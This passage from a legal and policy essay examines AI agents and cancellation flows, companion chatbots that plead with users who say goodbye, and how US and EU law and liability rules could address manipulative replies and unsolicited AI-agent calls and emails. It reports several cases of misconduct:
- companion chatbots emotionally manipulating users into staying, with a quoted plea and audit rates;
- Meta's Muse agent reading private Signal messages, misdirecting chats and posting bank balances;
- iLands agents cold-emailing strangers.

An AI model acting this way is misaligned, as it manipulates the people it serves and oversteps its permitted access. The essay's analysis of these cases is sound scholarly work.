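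So pleading text on a cancellation page will probably fail to stop an agent from cancelling, but confusing buttons may work. Pop-ups, which often carry retention offers, were a problem mainly for agents that worked from screenshots alone. Those agents avoided about 66 percent of pop-ups, while agents that could also read the page's code and find a faint close button avoided at least 93 percent.

These results need some caution because none of the tasks that Guo and colleagues describe involved cancelling anything, the participants were mostly young and well educated, and the agents ran on 2025 models that much stronger ones have since replaced. But even small error rates add up over a long process. An agent that handles each page correctly 90 percent of the time would get through four pages, the length of Amazon's old process, only about 66 percent of the time. A failed cancellation is also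 worse than an unwanted jacket, because the user may believe that the charges have stopped. A careful agent would save the confirmation and check the next card statement.

Sellers could also refuse to deal with agents. Guo and colleagues had to leave out websites whose captchas blocked them, and Hoofnagle had already listed captchas among the burdens that sellers should not impose on people cancelling. Sellers have a legitimate reason to check who is asking, since a stranger or a vindictive ex-partner could otherwise cut off somebody's phone service. A reasonable rule would be that if a business lets an agent subscribe using its user's login and stored card, the same login is enough to cancel. But none of the US rules described here mentions agents, and a seller might argue that a request from software is not a request "by a consumer".

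Retention offers may stop making sense if customers and sellers both use agents. The offers give a discount to the few customers who take the trouble to threaten to leave. An agent can threaten to leave every service its user pays for, every month, with almost no effort. Sellers would then have to give nearly everyone the lower price or stop offering it. If they stopped offering it, customers who really want to leave would benefit, because their agents could cancel without going through a retention offer first.

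Guo and colleagues recommend consistent, predictable interfaces, which would help people and agents alike. The EU's withdrawal button is a good model because an agent that has learned to find "withdraw from contract here" on one website can look for similar words on the next. Extending that button to cancellations at any time would help customers' agents more than a general duty to make cancelling "simple", which each seller can interpret differently when designing its pages.

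## When persuasion becomes unlawful manipulation

Few specific rules protect American adults on free plans when a companion chatbot urges them to stay. Washington's and Oregon's clauses on how chatbots respond to goodbyes cover minors, and cancellation rules apply only to paying customers. Otherwise, these adults depend on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every industry, and on similar state laws. The European Union also has general bans, some of which apply even if the user lost no money.

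A good test case is a reply from the audit of companion apps: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" In the main farewell experiment, people stayed for an average of 42 seconds after this reply, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye.

### Deception

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do about a product. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money, so deception is the easier charge to bring when the harm is small.

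Taken literally, "I need you" is false and could affect whether someone keeps using the app. But an adult who knows she is talking to software may hear it as dialogue, like a character's plea in a video game. When a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the statement. The case would be stronger against an app that advertises to lonely people or to children.

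False factual claims, such as a chatbot's offer to show a selfie it took today, are easier to challenge than the promise of "one more thing", because a language model can always produce one more thing when the user asks.

The 2016 settlement of the FTC and several states with the dating site Ashley Madison is a partial precedent. The FTC alleged that the site had used fake profiles of women to lure men into paying for membership. Those men believed that a real woman was interested in them and lost money as a result, whereas users of a free companion app pay nothing and usually know that the companion is not a real person.

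In July 2026 the FTC proposed a much broader theory of deception for AI. According to Techdirt's critical opinion piece *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), developers would probably be liable for false advertising if they steered a model's outputs toward objectives users don't expect without clearly disclosing this. An AI companion sold as a caring friend but trained to prolong conversations would fit that description.

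The FTC's proposal is about accuracy, and the agency does not seem to have had replies to users' farewells in mind. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes the proposal as a warning to companies that alter outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. Techdirt complains that the FTC did not identify a single deceived consumer. A case about replies to farewells would at least start with experimental evidence that they change what people do.

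### The three parts of unfairness

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. Under the test Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Substantial injury is the weakest part of the case against the plea, which delayed the average participant by 26 seconds. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, trivial or speculative harm does not count, and emotional distress is ordinarily not enough.

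Under the same statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial. Suppose an app hosts a million conversations a day, users say goodbye in 12 percent of them, and 31 percent of those goodbyes get a reply that keeps the user in the conversation for another 26 seconds. The replies would take up about 270 hours of users' time a day, or 98,000 hours a year. At $15 an hour, that time is worth roughly $1.5 million.

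A court might still refuse to add up the half-minutes of leisure that users lose. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit counted the time and trouble people spent recovering money taken with fraudulent cheques, but those people had lost money first. No court appears to have found a practice unfair only because it kept people in a free app. The FTC would have a better case if the plea led users to buy something, or if the agency could show that repeated pleas made teenagers lose sleep or depend more on the app. The farewell experiments did not measure either effect.

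On the second part, the operator can answer that the user is free to close the app. Participants in the experiment could easily leave by clicking a prominent "End Conversation" button, which appeared after the chatbot's reply, and confirming. A regular user also learns to expect the chatbot's pleas.

The FTC's 1980 statement is aimed at sellers who create or exploit an obstacle to people's free decisions, and that obstacle need not be a missing button. De Freitas and colleagues coded conversations in which participants wrote back after the plea, and 54 percent of those participants answered politely. One repeated that they were leaving and then kept reassuring the chatbot. The FTC could argue that the plea exploits a habit of courtesy that people can't easily suppress. That seems plausible for a child or for someone who has confided in the chatbot for a year, but much less so for an adult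 who has just started using it.

The third part favours the FTC. Companionship may well benefit users, but the relevant question is whether the plea to stay benefits them, and enjoyment did not explain why anyone stayed. Flourish, the wellness companion in the audit, used no manipulative replies. An operator could argue that some people want a clingy character and would find a polite goodbye out of place, but it could meet that demand with a setting that users turn on themselves.

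An unfairness case over one plea to an adult would probably fail on the injury requirement. A case about a pattern of pleas to minors, or about pleas that lead to purchases, would have a much better chance.

### What experiments on fixed screens established

The FTC's main cases on dark patterns have involved money and fixed screens. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million over allegations including that confusing button layouts led players to make unwanted purchases. The Amazon case concerned the pages for joining and leaving a paid membership.

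The best-known evidence that such designs work is *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz of the University of Chicago. FTC staff cited it in their 2022 report on dark patterns. In the first experiment, 1,963 American adults filled in a survey and were then told they had been given an identity-theft protection plan that would be free at first and then charge a monthly fee. They could keep the plan or decline it.

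The control group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The screen recommended accepting, and people had to click through "other options" to decline, then choose wording that implied they didn't care about their data. The third group saw aggressive dark patterns, which added several screens of information with countdown timers and a confusingly worded final question.

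| Screens | Accepted the plan | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% | – |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% | 2.3 times |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% | 3.7 times |

In the mild group, 25.8 percent accepted. If 11.3 percent would have accepted anyway, the design caused the other 14.5 percentage points, or 56 percent of acceptances. Someone who accepted after seeing the mild version therefore probably would not have done so on a plain screen. For the aggressive version, the design's share of acceptances rises to 73 percent.

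Aggressive patterns made people angry, but mild ones caused no comparable backlash. People with less education were especially susceptible to the mild ones. In the farewell experiments, the curiosity hook also provoked little backlash. A regulator that relies on complaints may therefore miss the milder designs.

A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested tactics individually. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked particularly well. A company can build any of these into a screen once and show it to everybody, so a regulator can test the same screen that customers saw, which is much harder with a chatbot.

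### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency wanted to know how the companies evaluated the safety of their chatbots as companions, limited their use by children and teenagers, and informed users and parents (Fortune, 2025). The orders also covered how the companies make money from engagement, which is directly relevant to how chatbots respond when users say goodbye.

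Lennett (2025) explains in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that the FTC can use such orders for broad studies without pursuing a specific enforcement case. More than a year later, the FTC does not appear to have published findings from the inquiry or sued a company over how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye.

Other legal action against chatbot companies has concerned different harms. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a €5 million data-protection fine against Replika and a 67-page complaint to the FTC. The fine was partly about age checks, and a complaint to the FTC is only a request for it to act. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, accusing it of spurring young people to commit crimes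 and violence, and has asked a court to stop it offering ChatGPT to minors. None of these actions is likely to settle whether it is unfair for a chatbot to plead with an adult who is trying to leave.

### Existing EU law

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading practices and aggressive ones, including those that use undue influence to bring about a "transactional decision" the consumer would not otherwise have made. Under the European Commission's guidance, continuing to use a service counts as such a decision. If courts agree, a plea that keeps someone in a free app can break the law even if they spend nothing. A regulator would still have to show that the plea was likely to change the decision of an average consumer or, if it targeted a vulnerable group, of an average member of that group.

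Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It looks like a closer fit, but it excludes practices already covered by the directive or by data-protection law. It also applies only to online platforms, which publish material supplied by their users. A companion app with a public gallery of user-made characters might qualify as a platform, but an app with a single character written by the company probably would not.

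The Commission has used other parts of the DSA against addictive design. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding against TikTok. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The case rests on the duty of very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks they create. Most companion apps are too small for that duty, even if they count as platforms.

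Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers AI systems whether or not they run on a platform. It bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same harm threshold.

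Another 26 seconds in a chat falls far short of significant harm. The act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, mention serious effects on health or finances and recognise that harm can accumulate. A companion that threatens suicide whenever the user tries to break up with it would more plausibly qualify, particularly if the user is young or unwell. The operator might argue, as under Washington's law, that nobody designed the threat. The recitals make clear that intent to cause harm is unnecessary, but it is unclear what "purposefully" requires when a model learns a tactic in training.

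Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the AI Act was not designed with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that chatbots usually face only minimal obligations under the Act.

### Two European proposals

Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* noted in August 2025 that "addictive design" had no official legal definition. The Commission has since used the term in two proposals, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

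The KIDS Act would cover companions and general-purpose chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not draw on a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Roeingh cites a bot that acts upset when a child leaves as one example of where normal use starts to become dependency.

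This standard suits harm that builds up gradually. A companion might tell a child that it missed them, promise always to be there and invite them back, and each message could look harmless by itself. But providers would have to predict dependency before it appeared, and Roeingh doubts that anyone can draw the boundary clearly. A rule on farewells is narrower but much easier to check.

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its Article 10 repeats much of the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces but extends it to every trader with an online interface, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The ban would cover companion apps, though companies might dispute whether an individual reply is part of an interface.

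The proposal also blacklists ten dark patterns, which would be unlawful in all circumstances. One is repeatedly trying to get people to reverse a decision, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). A chatbot that pleaded three times with a user to stay after they said goodbye could plausibly fall under it, but a single attempt to keep the user talking would probably have to be challenged under the general ban.

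*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points to two other clarifications. Continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision, and vulnerability could result from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. Under the second change, a regulator could perhaps assess an agent's plea from the viewpoint of a recently bereaved person, but the circumstance would have to be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

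Article 17 covers addictive features, including some AI interactions that simulate a relationship to keep people engaged. Adults would be able to turn these features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital-rights group EDRi, compares the result to cookie banners, which leave users to protect themselves through tedious settings.

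Her criticism is especially strong for farewells, because users would have to find the switch before they knew they needed it, and those most attached to a companion are probably the least likely to turn it off. She also warns that companies could use the switch as a defence against a charge of manipulation, and asks for the text to rule that out.

The think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category, arguing that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that defining them by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too. The objection is a serious problem for a rule about autoplay, because nobody can say how much watching is too much. It matters less for exit resistance, because the user has already said she wants to stop.

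The Commission's impact assessment treats lost time as a consumer harm, which would help overcome the main weakness of an American unfairness case. According to 张's report, the assessment estimates that the proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including lost time, at a recurring cost to businesses of about €678 million. These figures cover everything in the proposal, from influencer marketing to subscriptions, so they are of little use for assessing chatbots.

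Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that every online subscription would also need a termination button, which would extend the EU's existing withdrawal button well beyond the first 14 days. Fines could reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. Companies would then have 12 months to comply.

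### Proving what a chatbot says

Customers who tried to cancel Amazon Prime online went through much the same four pages, so a few screenshots could show a court what they had faced. A chatbot, however, may answer the same goodbye politely one day and plead with the user to stay the next. A single transcript can show that the chatbot sometimes pleads, but not how often. A regulator therefore has to send many goodbyes and estimate how often the chatbot responds badly.

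Suppose a chatbot pleads in 5 percent of its replies. The chance that *n* independent replies contain no pleading is 0.95^*n*, which first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 59 (0.95^59 is about 0.049). A regulator that collects 59 independent replies and finds no pleading can therefore rule out a rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, but it would need more replies to rule out lower rates.

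| Rate to rule out | Clean replies needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

None of Flourish's 200 replies to goodbyes pleaded with the user to stay, which rules out a rate above about 1.5 percent. That is good evidence that the app doesn't routinely plead with users, but a rate of 1 percent would still produce 1,000 pleas for every 100,000 goodbyes.

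When some replies are manipulative, the regulator needs to estimate the rate as a range. The audit classed 62 of Replika's 200 replies, or 31 percent, as manipulative. The standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69 / 200), or about 3.3 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction. The slightly more accurate Wilson interval is 25 to 38 percent. Replika could reasonably dispute the exact figure, but it could not attribute the whole result to chance.

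The calculation assumes that the replies are independent, which is reasonable because the researchers created a new Replika profile for each conversation. On an app with many characters, a tester might instead collect ten replies from each of 20 characters, and a possessive character will tend to plead every time. If replies from the same character have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 replies provide only as much information as about 54 independent ones (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). The range around 31 percent would then widen to about 20 to 44 percent.

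Tests with new profiles show only how a chatbot treats strangers, and it may behave differently with someone who has talked to it every night for two years. An operator could also learn a regulator's stock farewells and program a non-manipulative reply to each one, so testers need to vary their wording.

Even a precise rate doesn't prove that the replies changed anybody's behaviour, which matters under both American unfairness law and the EU's rules on manipulation. A regulator could test this with a randomised experiment like the one on farewells. The think tank EPC argues in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that enforcement of existing EU rules is already too complicated and slow. Having to run a new experiment for every chatbot would make this worse.

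A regulator could save considerable work if it can obtain the operator's own records. It could then draw a random sample of real goodbyes, including those from long-term users, and see how long people stayed after each kind of reply. The operator may also have already run the experiment by comparing versions of its chatbot on randomly chosen users.

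## Who is liable, and how the rules are enforced

Anyone who wants to take action over an unlawful message has to identify who is responsible for it. This is harder when an AI agent chose the recipient, because the person who set the agent's goal may not know that the recipient exists. Responsibility might fall on the agent's owner, the platform that runs it, the developer of the underlying model or, for a personal agent, the user it writes on behalf of.

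### Who makes a phone call

The FCC's main decision on this question began when Philip Charvat sued EchoStar, whose satellite television service later became part of Dish Network, over 30 telemarketing calls, 27 of them prerecorded. EchoStar replied that independent retailers had made the calls, and a federal appeals court asked the FCC for its view.

Under the FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2013), a person "initiates" a call by taking the steps necessary to physically place it. Several states had argued that Dish also initiated its retailers' calls, since the retailers would not have made them without being paid. The FCC thought this interpretation would cover people with almost no connection to a call, such as a manufacturer whose products a shop advertises by phone. A seller might still initiate a call if it gave the caller specific and comprehensive instructions on when and how to make it.

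A seller that doesn't initiate a call can still be liable for it under the law of agency, in which an "agent" is a person who acts for someone else. This is clearest when the caller has agreed to work under the seller's control. A seller may also be liable if its own conduct leads people to reasonably believe that the caller represents it, for example by letting the caller use its trade name and customer records. And it may be liable for calls it never authorised if it knowingly accepts the benefits.

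The FCC reasoned that the seller is best placed to supervise its telemarketers, who may be insolvent, abroad or impossible to identify, and that suing a few of them achieves little if the seller has thousands. But it did not impose strict liability, and a seller is not responsible for a call merely because it benefited. Commissioner Ajit Pai, who dissented in part, would have held sellers liable for any call on their behalf that violated the do-not-call rules, even if they did not control the telemarketer.

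Courts don't have to follow the FCC's guidance on agency law. Kelley Drye's *DC Circuit Court holds that FCC Guidance on Agency Law* reports that an appeals court reached that conclusion in January 2014, long before *McLaughlin* gave courts more freedom to depart from the FCC's interpretations of the rest of the TCPA. Courts have still applied agency law themselves to calls made on a company's behalf. In 2019, another appeals court upheld a $61 million judgment against Dish over about 51,000 calls that one of its retailers had made to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry.

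The law of agency doesn't fit an AI agent well, because only a person can be an agent in the legal sense. American law has generally treated a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. So a company that runs its own AI voice agent makes the calls itself, and nobody needs to ask whether it authorised them. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company runs the agent for somebody else.

### Apps that send messages for their users

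In 2015 the FCC considered three phone apps that texted people on behalf of their users. It asked who had decided whether to send each message, to whom, when and in what words.

| App | What the user did | What the app did | Who initiated the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouMail | Chose which callers would get an automatic reply to a voicemail, and whether to add a message | Sent the reply | The user |
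| TextMe | Tapped "invite your friends", selected contacts and tapped again to send | Wrote the invitation and sent it | The user |
| Glide, as critics described it | Little or nothing | Wrote an invitation and sent it to every contact on the phone | Glide |

The FCC added that a platform might count as the initiator if it knowingly let clients use it for unlawful calls. It later fined a calling platform, Dialing Services, $2.88 million, according to Inside Privacy. An earlier investigation had held the company responsible for more than 4.7 million calls to mobile phones in three months. The FCC rejected the company's defence that it was a "mere conduit", noting that it let clients disguise their phone numbers and had apparently helped to create the messages, according to JD Supra.

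### One email from iLands

An iLands agent called Leo Ashford emailed Ernie Smith to offer him paid research, and that email counts as commercial under CAN-SPAM. It came from the platform's domain, iLands.app, as did the similar pitches that Tedium describes, most of which asked for around $25. Smith complained that the platform's approach did not respect CAN-SPAM. Suppose he was right, and the email lacked a postal address and a notice explaining how to opt out.

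Under the U.S. Code, a person initiates a commercial email by originating it, transmitting it or procuring its transmission, and several people can initiate the same email. Procuring means intentionally paying or inducing "another person" to initiate the email on one's behalf. Ashford is an AI agent, not a person, so its owner can't have procured the email from it. But if Ashford is a tool, the owner originated the email by using it.

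iLands could argue that it only carried the message, since the act exempts "routine conveyance". But this exemption covers messages for which another person has identified the recipients or provided their addresses, and it appears that no person chose Smith. iLands would have to argue that the owner identified him by using Ashford as a tool, which would make the owner an initiator. If iLands instead argued that Ashford acted independently of the owner, it would lose the exemption. It would therefore be difficult for the owner and the platform both to escape. A court might hesitate to read the exemption so strictly, because the same reading could expose an ordinary mail provider whose customer uses an agent. But an ordinary mail provider doesn't also run the software that chose the recipient.

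It is less clear that iLands procured the email from the owner, who is a person. The company's founder said it was covering much of the agents' computing costs, but that support was for everything the agents did, not cold emails specifically. The iLands home page is better evidence of procurement, because it presented cold emails as success stories. In the 2013 ruling, the FCC noted that a seller might be bound by a telemarketer's conduct if the seller knew about the conduct and failed to end the relationship, or in some cases if it promoted or celebrated the telemarketer. The ruling interpreted the TCPA, but a court could reason similarly about email.

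The model's developer is the least likely to be liable. It supplied a general-purpose model, didn't know about Smith and had no stake in a $25 sale. Even if the model had learned in training to write to strangers, the developer would have only a distant role in the events, and the FCC decided in Dish's case that such a role was not enough.

To get damages under CAN-SPAM from a defendant who initiated an email, a state must usually also show that the defendant knew about the conduct that broke the law, or that the circumstances implied such knowledge. An owner who never looked at Ashford's outbox could probably avoid damages. iLands would find that harder, because it runs the mail system and had received complaints.

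### One message from Muse

*This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes a Meta employee who received an unexpected reminder from Muse on her personal phone. The reminder was to answer a message from her sister on the encrypted app Signal.

Meta is clearly responsible here, because it built and runs the agent, and the employee doesn't seem to have asked for the reminder. But none of the contact statutes clearly applies, because the reminder was not a phone call, didn't advertise anything and went to Muse's own user. Privacy law might apply to reading the Signal message, but that is a separate issue from sending the reminder.

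A personal agent like Muse might read in its user's messages that her boiler is leaking, find a plumber and ring his mobile in an artificial voice without the consent the TCPA requires. If the user knew nothing about the call, the company running the agent is in Glide's position and should be liable. If the agent showed her the plumber's number and she tapped "Call", she looks more like a TextMe user and could owe the plumber $500, even though the company designed the button and wrote every word of the call.

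Companies therefore have an incentive to ask users for approval, because a tap may transfer liability from a company that understands the TCPA to a user who has never heard of it. Approval also protects recipients, but only when the user reads what she approves. A standing permission raises the same liability problem. YouMail's users gave standing permission, but its texts went only to people who had just called them. A user who switches on "contact people for me" leaves nearly every later decision to the company's software, so the company should remain liable for the resulting calls.

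### Strict liability or foreseeability

Under strict liability, an operator would be liable whenever its agent broke a rule about contacting people, even if no one could have foreseen the violation. The alternative is to hold the operator liable only for conduct that a reasonable operator would have foreseen and prevented.

Existing law sometimes imposes liability regardless of fault and sometimes makes it depend on what a business knew or how careful it was. A caller that makes an artificial-voice call without consent owes $500 even if it believed the call was lawful, and its knowledge affects only whether a court may triple the award. For do-not-call violations, a seller has a defence if it followed reasonable procedures with due care. One CAN-SPAM provision makes a business liable for benefiting from emails with false sender information only if it knew or should have known about the emails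 and took no reasonable action.

A foreseeability requirement protects operators from liability for freak events and deliberate misuse by users. In the 2013 proceeding, Dish argued that liability for its retailers' calls would be "unpredictable, unlimited and uncontrollable". The FCC answered that sellers could choose reputable telemarketers, monitor them and require them by contract to cover any losses. An AI platform can supervise its agents even more closely, because every message passes through its systems. But it would recover very little from a contract that shifts losses to an owner with a $20 account.

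A recipient may also be unable to prove what an operator foresaw. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported, from internal company posts, that Muse had sent users chats that seemed meant for other people. Constantin's *An extreme privacy violation* (2026) adds that Muse had posted bank balances and that Meta called the cases isolated incidents. Meta might say that it could not have foreseen the first misdirected chat. It could hardly say so about the next one, but a stranger who received that chat would normally have no access to the internal posts proving that Meta knew about the first.

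Liability also depends heavily on how specifically a court defines what the operator had to foresee. Anyone could have predicted that thousands of agents with email accounts and a need for money would write to strangers, but not that an agent would write to Ernie Smith about the history of the 404 error. If courts require the particular message to be foreseeable, almost nothing an AI agent does will meet the test. If they require only the type of behaviour to be foreseeable, the standard comes close to strict liability for operators of agents that can send email.

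Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

The standard of liability should probably depend on the type of rule. Operators should be strictly liable for breaking rules that software can check before a message or call goes out, such as whether a recipient has refused contact, whether a call needs consent and whether an email has an opt-out notice. Operators can comply with those rules cheaply, and they know far better than recipients why a check failed. A foreseeability standard is more suitable for harm that depends on what a message says, such as an accusation that an agent makes up, because an operator can reduce that risk but can't remove it with a simple check.

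### What 40 calls and 40 emails cost the sender

Statutory damages are fixed sums that a person can claim without proving a loss, which makes it possible to sue over a message that wasted only a minute. The table compares 40 artificial-voice calls to a mobile phone without consent with 40 commercial emails that lacked an opt-out notice. Jeff Sebo received about that many iLands emails in a week, although some were probably not commercial.

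| Who sues | 40 unlawful AI-voice calls | 40 unlawful emails |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient | $20,000, or up to $60,000 if the violation was wilful or knowing | Nothing |
| A state attorney general | $20,000, or up to $60,000 | Up to $10,000, or $30,000 if tripled |
| An internet access provider | Nothing | Up to $1,000, or $3,000 if tripled |

The email amounts in the table are also harder to recover than they appear. For a missing opt-out notice, a state has to show both knowledge and a pattern or practice of violations, and a provider has to show that the violations harmed it. The FTC can seek a penalty of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of CAN-SPAM, but it is unlikely to open a case over 40 emails to one professor.

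Phone calls interrupt people more than emails do, so it makes sense for the law to punish them more severely, but that doesn't justify awarding thousands of dollars for a call and nothing for an email. The difference came from a political bargain. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, counts 36 states with spam laws before 2003, 26 of which let recipients sue. According to *Just who is an Internet access service provider under CAN-SPAM?*, leaving out a private right of action was a minimum condition for passing the federal act. Congress then overrode most of the state laws. Recipients can still sue over deceptive emails in a few states, including California, where they can claim up to $1,000 per email.

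Private lawsuits have drawbacks too. A dissenting FCC commissioner predicted that trial lawyers would benefit most from the agency's 2015 order on the TCPA. CAN-SPAM attracted professional plaintiffs even though it gives no general right to sue. James Gordon, who hosted a few email accounts on his own domain, claimed to be an internet access provider and sued the marketing company Virtumundo for millions of dollars over about 13,800 emails. He lost, and *Death of the Spam Wrangler* explains that private plaintiffs have since had to show actual harm.

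A much smaller award could deter senders without turning lawsuits into a business. If an email wastes 30 seconds and the recipient's time is worth $15 an hour, the harm is about 12.5 cents. If only one unlawful email in 100 leads to a claim, the award would have to be $12.50 to make the sender pay for all the harm. Congress could let recipients claim $25 for each commercial email that arrives after they refuse, up to $1,000 per sender. A professor who refused further emails after the first of 40 could claim $975 for the other 39 if the refusal applied to the whole platform.

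Large penalties have little effect if nobody can collect them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed about $208 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790. Many of the callers were abroad or had no money.

### Tracing and blocking calls

Because fines were hard to collect, regulators put more responsibility on the phone companies that carry unlawful calls. Since 2021, the FCC has required large carriers to authenticate caller ID on internet-based networks. The caller's carrier digitally signs the call and states how confident it is that the caller may use the number shown. The recipient's carrier can check the signature to detect tampering.

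A signature is evidence only about the phone number and doesn't show whether anyone wants the call, so a company that rents a number legitimately can get the highest rating for 10,000 unlawful AI calls. Signatures also tend to disappear when a call crosses older equipment that can't carry them.

In a traceback, an industry group asks the carrier that delivered an unlawful call which company passed it the call, then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the original customer. With an AI agent, that customer may be a platform serving thousands of agent owners. Platforms would need to keep records linking each call to an account, or the trace would stop before it reached the person who set the agent's goal.

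The Robocall Mitigation Database lets the FCC act against carriers. Phone companies must register in it and describe how they prevent unlawful calls, and other carriers must refuse calls that come directly from unlisted companies. The FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database in August 2025. The database still has weaknesses, and Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports billions of illegal robocalls a month.

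On 19 November 2026 the FCC also voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers. *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026) describes the vote as part of a campaign against robocalls and Chinese espionage. It is too early to measure the effect, and a caller could presumably still get US numbers through another company.

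The overall figures don't show whether authentication reduced unwanted calls. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024. These totals include wanted calls, such as appointment reminders, so unlawful calls could have fallen while the total rose. Robocall complaints to the FTC fell from more than 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to about 1.1 million in 2024, but people may have complained less because their phones labelled or silenced more calls, or because they had given up on complaining.

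The evidence for blocking a particular source is better. In July 2022 the FCC ordered phone companies to stop carrying calls from one large operation that sold car warranties. The FCC later reported that car warranty calls had fallen by 99 percent. Such a large drop so soon after the order is hard to explain by a general trend. Regulators could get similar results with AI agents when most unlawful calls come from a few platforms, but probably not when thousands of people run their own agents.

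### Filtering email

CAN-SPAM does not seem to have reduced spam much. One security company found that 97 percent of spam still broke the law in 2004, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The FTC got no extra money to enforce the act. Spam still makes up nearly half of all email, about 160 billion messages a day, and that share is not much lower than when Congress passed the act.

Most people see little spam because mail providers filter it out, and Koebler credits Google and other providers with largely solving the problem. CAN-SPAM, which the FTC enforces, leaves providers free to refuse mail under their own policies. The success of filtering doesn't prove that law can't work, because Congress overrode the strictest state laws, including opt-in rules in California and Delaware, before anyone could see how well they worked.

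Cutting off a source has worked quickly against spam, as it has against calls. In November 2008, internet companies disconnected McColo, a California hosting firm whose servers controlled several large spam networks. Worldwide spam fell by at least half almost overnight, but returned to its earlier level within months as the spammers moved elsewhere.

Google tightened its rules for bulk senders in February 2024. Besides handling unsubscribe requests, senders must authenticate their mail and keep the share that recipients report as spam below 0.3 percent. Google said that Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages that year. That is a large change in senders' behaviour, but authenticated messages can still be spam.

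Google's limit on spam reports works much like strict liability for a platform. If a domain sends 5,000 messages, 15 spam reports are enough to reach the limit, regardless of who instructed the agents or whether anyone foresaw the emails. Since all iLands agents write from one domain, a few irritating ones can damage delivery for the rest. This gives the platform a strong reason to control its agents, but it may be unfair to those that didn't prompt complaints, and no court reviews Google's decision.

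AI agents also weaken some of the signals that spam filters use. Bulk spam is easy to recognise partly because millions of people get nearly the same text, while an agent can write a different email to each person. A personal agent is even harder to filter, because it writes from an account its user has used normally for years. Even a new sender can get through. The agent that emailed Bruce Schneier did so from its own mail server.

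### Verifiable identities for agents

One response is to give each agent an identity that recipients can check. Tobin South and colleagues proposed in 2025 that agents carry a signed credential showing who authorised them and what they may do. Engineers are developing a standard that would let bots prove to websites which company operates them. A mail provider could use similar credentials to sort agents' messages into a separate folder or reject those without an accountable operator.

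This would have helped the man who came to buy Matt Robb's keyboard, because he thought he was writing to Robb, not Muse. It would have helped Smith much less, because he could already see that AI agents from iLands were writing to him.

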